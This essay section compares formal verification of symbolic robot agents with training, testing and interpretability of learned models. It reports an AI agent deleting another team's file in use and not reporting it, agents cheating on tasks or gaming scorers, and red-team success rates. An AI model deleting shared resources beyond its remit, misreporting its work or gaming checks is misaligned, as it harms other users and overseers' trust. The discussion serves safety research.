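AI systems can now write proofs that pass a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step. This does little for AJPF, which already runs automatically and whose running time goes into building states. It matters more for theorem proving, which Dennis and colleagues say gives stronger and more general results but takes a lot of time and skill. If AI does much of that work, engineers could use theorem proving for decision programs too large to check state by state.

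Winikoff's rubbish robot shows what they would gain. Winikoff also gave an informal proof that the robot finishes its job, using a score that falls as it works:

M = h/2 + Σ w(square)

h is the amount of rubbish the robot is holding. For each square on the robot's map, w is the amount of rubbish the map shows there, or N + 1 if the contents are unknown, where N is the most rubbish any square can hold. Sensing an unknown square lowers its w to N or less. Picking up rubbish moves it from the map to h, where it counts half as much towards M, and dropping it in a bin reduces h to zero. Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot never makes two moves in a row. So M keeps falling until it reaches zero, when the robot is holding nothing and its map shows no rubbish. This argument works for a grid of any size, whereas an exhaustive check must be repeated for each size.

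The proof had gaps, which Winikoff used to show how easily people overlook assumptions. It assumed that there was at least one bin and that the map was accurate. If the map shows rubbish in a square that is empty, the robot tries forever to pick it up. A proof checker would expose both gaps, because M does not fall when the robot picks up nothing, and the robot cannot go to a bin if there are none.

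A proof checker would not necessarily detect that the goal is wrong. Winikoff defined success as the map showing no rubbish. If the map shows a square as clean when it contains rubbish, the robot never goes there and can satisfy this definition while the rubbish remains. Even a flawless machine-checked proof would establish only that the map shows no rubbish. The goal should have been that the squares themselves are clean, and proving that would require an assumption about the map's accuracy.

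When proofs take less work, engineers can more easily show that a program meets its specification, but they still need a good specification and a realistic model of the environment. AI may help with these too. Dennis and colleagues chose the percepts by hand and thought that much of this work could be automated, so that engineers would not overlook possible inputs. People still have to decide whether the property is the one they want. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating temporal-logic properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can compare them with the requirements. For example, someone reading "the robot's map eventually shows no rubbish" would have a fair chance of noticing what the property leaves out.

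## Machine learning and the comparison with learning-centred AI safety

Fisher's proofs are about programs that people wrote, with beliefs and plans that a checker can read. But much of the software in a modern robot learns from examples or by trial and error, and its behaviour comes from millions of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. Fisher, Dennis and Webster admitted in their 2013 article that they had not yet considered planning or learning in detail. How much a proof still covers depends on whether the learned component supplies the agent's beliefs, handles planning and control beneath the agent, or makes the decisions itself.

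### Learned perception

If a neural network classifies camera images and a translator turns its output into the percept `pedestrian`, AJPF's result still holds, because AJPF checks the agent with and without that percept, whatever its source. But it is harder to argue that the percept is true. Engineers can often trace a laser scanner's errors to a physical cause and bound them, while an image classifier may fail on a picture that looks to a person just like the ones it gets right.

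A classifier also usually produces a score, so someone has to choose a threshold. If the network gives a shape a score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 produces `pedestrian` and a threshold of 0.9 does not. The car stops with the first threshold and drives on with the second, but AJPF verifies the same agent in both cases. A score of 0.7 also doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance that the shape is a pedestrian. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) warns that neural networks can be unreliable or overconfident, and suggests giving agents probabilistic beliefs.

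In Muehlhauser's interview, Fisher gave a similar example of a property requiring at least an 80% probability that a robot believes someone has made a request and then intends to reply within 30 seconds. He said that researchers had not yet studied such combinations of logics in much detail. Even with a suitable logic, engineers would need evidence about how often the classifier is right.

### Learned planning and control

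If a learned planner offers routes to the agent, AJPF can still prove that the agent never picks a route it believes is unsafe. The rescue rover argument also needed a proof that every suggested route includes the target, which the team got by modelling the planner's algorithm. A neural network has no comparable algorithm to model. However, a short conventional program could check each route as it arrives and reject any that misses the target. Such checks work well when a plan is easier to check than to find, but less well when the plan's safety depends on how the world will respond.

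Control is harder, particularly with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The training often takes place in a simulator, so Fisher's 2021 warning about small errors in environment models applies. Such errors matter so much partly because training pushes the controller towards the limits of what the simulator allows. For example, a car might earn more reward for arriving sooner, in a simulator where the brakes slow it at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it can stop in 40 m, so it learns to brake 41 m from an obstacle. If the real brakes slow it at only 4.5 m/s², it needs about 44 m and hits the obstacle at 5.6 m/s. The decision agent may have chosen correctly to stop, and its proof would be unaffected.

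A robot might also learn new plans for the agent itself. Luckcuck and colleagues think their architecture, in which a BDI agent makes the executive decisions, should extend to such systems if the agent and the component that explains its choices can both read the stored plans. But adding a plan changes the program, so the old proof no longer covers it and engineers would have to run AJPF again. A robot could hardly do this in the middle of a task, since one restricted check on the satellite took over an hour.

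### A learned model that makes the decisions

Language-model agents are the clearest current example of learned decision-making. The developer gives a language model a task and access to a computer, and the model chooses its own actions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often such agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

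Fisher's proof does not cover that choice. The model has no list of plans for AJPF to run and no store of beliefs for it to read. Testing every input is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible messages of 100 words, which is far too many to test even if very few make sense.

A verified program could still stand between the model and the computer. Fisher mentioned to Muehlhauser that some roboticists add a "governor", which assesses a proposed action before the robot takes it, and he suggested viewing it as an additional agent that decides what to permit. In the file example, engineers could try to prove

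□(A permit_deletion → B unused)

The governor permits a deletion only if it believes that nobody is using the file. To protect the other team, it would need to get `unused` from the storage system's records, because the model's account might be wrong. It would also have to control every way of deleting a file. Language-model agents can write and run their own scripts, so checking only the actions they announce would not be enough.

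A governor like this seems well worth having for a few dangerous actions that engineers can describe precisely. It would do little about bad code or misleading summaries, because nobody has a short formal rule that identifies them.

### Fisher's case against learned decisions

Fisher's 2021 slides recommend machine learning for pattern recognition and adaptation, and symbolic agents for decisions and explanations. One reason, which Fisher (2025) gives in *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter*, is that any argument that a data-driven system behaves correctly is probabilistic and usually depends on an unknown data distribution. He concludes that we cannot rely on such systems in safety-critical areas like autonomous decision-making in robots.

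The article is mainly about policy. Fisher believes that an "AI bubble" may burst and that robotics could lose public confidence and research funding as a result. He points out that control, fault diagnosis and localisation do not need AI, and that robots could still be built for a number of fields if data-driven AI suddenly disappeared. He wants the government to treat robotics as a separate field and to plan how to retrain AI professionals after a crash. He also writes that the practical uses of AI "appear limited to obvious pattern recognition/generation areas", and that generative AI significantly reduces the productivity of experts.

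The first of these judgements now looks wrong. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which is hard to describe as obvious pattern recognition. These proofs also make the claim about experts look doubtful, at least in mathematics. The predicted crash has not happened either.

The use of machine learning in mathematics does offer Fisher's approach some support. When a learned model writes a formal proof, a proof checker, which is a small symbolic program, accepts or rejects it. Mathematicians can then trust the proof without trusting the model, which is close to the division of labour that Fisher recommends for robots. However, a robot's decision program needs information about the physical world, which a proof checker does not.

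Fisher's safety argument also doesn't depend on AI being weak, since a very capable model can still fail in ways that nobody can bound. But a component shouldn't be ruled out only because the evidence for it is probabilistic. Engineers accept brakes and sensors with known failure rates, and Fisher's own robots need them. His point about unknown data is much stronger. If nobody knows how the conditions a robot will meet differ from its training data, a failure rate measured on that data may be a poor predictor of how often the robot will fail in use.

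Fisher expects "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine symbolic and data-driven AI, to bring benefits without any of the drawbacks of purely data-driven AI. This seems too optimistic. If a learned perception system fails to recognise a pedestrian, a verified agent will act as if no pedestrian were there, just as an unverified one would.

### Whether there is a layer to verify

Another difficulty is that a capable system may have no separate decision layer. In a language-model agent, the same network reads the instructions, makes the plan and picks each action. Fisher had only anecdotal evidence that layered designs were becoming more common, so he cannot assume that future systems will have them. Agiollo and Omicini describe an opposite trend, in which developers who build agents from popular learned models increasingly ignore concepts such as belief and intention, or consider them unnecessary.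 They call this "eliminativism", after earlier work by Ricci and colleagues.

The best reply is that Fisher is making a recommendation for critical systems, not describing all AI. The 2025 article fits this reading, since it calls for symbolic components to make "all critical decisions". The recommendation could be right even if most developers build something else, and a regulator could require a separate decision layer in a nuclear robot whatever software companies do.

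Evidence would undermine the recommendation if it showed that separating the decisions makes the system much less useful, or that the important decisions cannot be separated. This probably varies by application. The nuclear robot's agent has one plan and hardly reduces the robot's usefulness. Driving is less clear. Overtaking is a discrete choice that an agent could make, but a driver also gives way by slowing slightly, and a learned controller might do this without anything that looks like a decision. In open-ended computer work, a harmful choice may be one command among hundreds.

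Fisher has also made a stronger claim than this reply supports. Muehlhauser asked him whether a logical agent could stay at the top of a system that approached human-like general reasoning, or whether something more flexible and probabilistic would have to replace it. Fisher thought the logical agent could stay, perhaps with other reasoning components added. Checking quickly becomes computationally demanding, so it's doubtful that such an agent could be fully verified. Verifying a small agent that can veto a few actions is more plausible, but other components would then make most of the system's decisions.

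### Attempts to combine the two

Many researchers are trying to combine BDI agents with machine learning. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers on this, including work on agents that only resemble the BDI design. Of these papers, 81 use learning to represent beliefs, to plan, or both, and 50 use large language models. Only seven deal with belief revision, which is how an agent resolves conflicts between new information and what it already believes. Agiollo and Omicini suggest this is probably because such steps need some kind of formal checking, which is very difficult with most learned models.

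Some of the designs would suit Fisher's approach. In a 2021 system by Montagna and colleagues, a decision tree (a learned series of simple tests) suggests an action and adds the suggestion to the agent's beliefs. The agent then decides whether to follow it or to use knowledge that experts wrote in. This agent is written in Jason, whereas AJPF checks programs written in Gwendolen. But a similar agent in Gwendolen could have a rule that it never follows a suggestion it believes is dangerous, and AJPF could check that the agent obeys the rule.

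Other designs share little with Fisher's except the vocabulary. In several, the "beliefs" are notes in ordinary language, or information spread through a language model's parameters, and the model also chooses the actions. An engineer can read the notes, but no explicit rule connects them to the actions. The survey's figures therefore show a lot of interest in combining the approaches, but much less progress on proving anything about the combined systems.

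The practical tools also lag behind. Agiollo and Omicini found no framework for connecting advanced learned perception to popular agent languages such as Jason, and only 38 of the 98 papers came with public code.

### Rules and values

Learning-centred AI safety seeks safe behaviour from learned models by training, testing and inspecting them, and it starts from a different kind of specification. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Model Spec now centres on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also has a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict.

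These values cover far more than any list of AJPF properties. The cruise-control agent that overrode its driver satisfied its formal property because nobody had specified that the driver should stay in charge. A model trained to respect human agency might have left the driver in control without a specific rule to do so. However, no checker can establish that a model respects human agency in every case, and reasonable people could disagree about what such respect requires when the driver is about to crash.

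Well-chosen examples can make the values more precise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples give little guidance on hard cases because several considerations already settle their answers. A specification for a learned model is also partly an aspiration. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated document. A Gwendolen agent can also fall short of its specification, but AJPF can return the exact run in which it does.

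### Failure rates and proofs

Testing measures how often a system misbehaves. Gray Swan's cheating test, as Faisal describes it, has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. AJPF could not have found this difference, which would matter to anyone choosing between the two models.

The 0.8% is an average over the 25 scenarios. It could mean that the model cheats about once in 125 runs whatever the task, or that it cheats in a fifth of runs in one scenario and never in the others. The second possibility would be much worse for someone whose work resembles that one scenario. If each task carried an independent 0.8% risk, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks would be about 55%.

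If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, all drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. The count may also miss some failures. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

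A proof shows that the agent follows the rule in every situation the model includes, however rare. It does not show how often reality falls outside that model. A test can reveal problems that nobody thought to model, such as a real camera mistaking a shadow for a wall. A 0.8% failure rate therefore can't replace a proof, and a proof does not imply that the whole robot fails less than 0.8% of the time.

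The difference matters most when someone is trying to cause a failure. In Gray Swan's public competition of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to misbehave. Only 2.8% of the attempts worked, but about a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. An attacker can keep trying and reuse whatever works. An attacker who can only choose among the modelled percepts will never find a sequence that makes a verified agent break the proved rule. But an attacker could still fool the sensors, and a learned image classifier may be the easiest part to fool.

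The two kinds of system also tend to fail differently. A verified agent that receives the same false percepts in the same state will usually repeat its mistake, which helps an investigator to reproduce it. A language-model agent may do a task properly several times and then cheat. It may also satisfy the scorer without doing the task, and a passing score can hide that failure.

### Reading a network's reasons

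Inspection comes closest to what Fisher wants, because it aims to explain why a model acts as it does. Earlier researchers had found neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, hard to interpret, partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for an Anthropic research programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

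One neuron in their study adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is easy to read, but we can't tell from its activation alone which John the model is processing. Facts also tend to be spread across many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) applies this to safety. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The study also found that most of the "unlearning" methods it tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it from the model. Testing the model's answers could easily miss this, so inspection is an important addition.

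None of this yet gives a language model anything like the nuclear robot's belief `too_close`. The robot's program defines exactly what follows from that belief, whereas researchers have to infer a neuron's role from samples and experiments. If researchers could one day read a network's beliefs reliably, engineers might monitor whether it follows rules about them. But a proof in Fisher's sense would require the readings to be correct in every state, including those nobody sampled.

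For now, the two approaches suit different systems. Fisher's approach fits a machine with a few critical decisions, clear rules and inputs that engineers can list. Training and testing are the only realistic option for most of what a general-purpose assistant does, and are also needed for the learned perception in Fisher's robots. An inspection robot could use a language model to discuss the day's work with its operator, while an agent with a single plan decides whether to stop.

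### Proofs for powerful learned systems

Some researchers want much stronger guarantees for learned systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of the acceptable effects on that world, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification in the model. The certificate could bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

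This is more ambitious than Fisher's proposal because it is about outcomes. In the earlier notation, Dalrymple and colleagues want something like □¬bad, or a low probability of "bad", within a model of the world. Fisher aims only for □B¬bad, which needs no such model. His doubts about models of real environments apply directly to their plan.

Andrew Dickson criticised hopes of this kind in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems too complex to model well, such as human biology, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would come soon enough to help much.

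Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replied to this and other criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that the guarantees were always relative to a model, and that the model can include uncertainty about the world. This answers the charge that the proposal promises certainty, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a good enough model of a cell or a city. Dickson's doubt that AI would help now looks wrong about writing proofs, which AI systems do very well, but being better at proofs doesn't provide the missing measurements.

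Dickson's essay is not about Fisher, and most of it does not apply to claims about an agent's choices. AJPF's result concerns a program, which is a system of symbols, and Fisher agrees that it does not guarantee what happens outside the program. The criticism applies when engineers combine that result with assumptions about sensors and movement to conclude that a robot will find a trapped person. That conclusion is about the physical world, and it is only as reliable as the measurements behind those assumptions.
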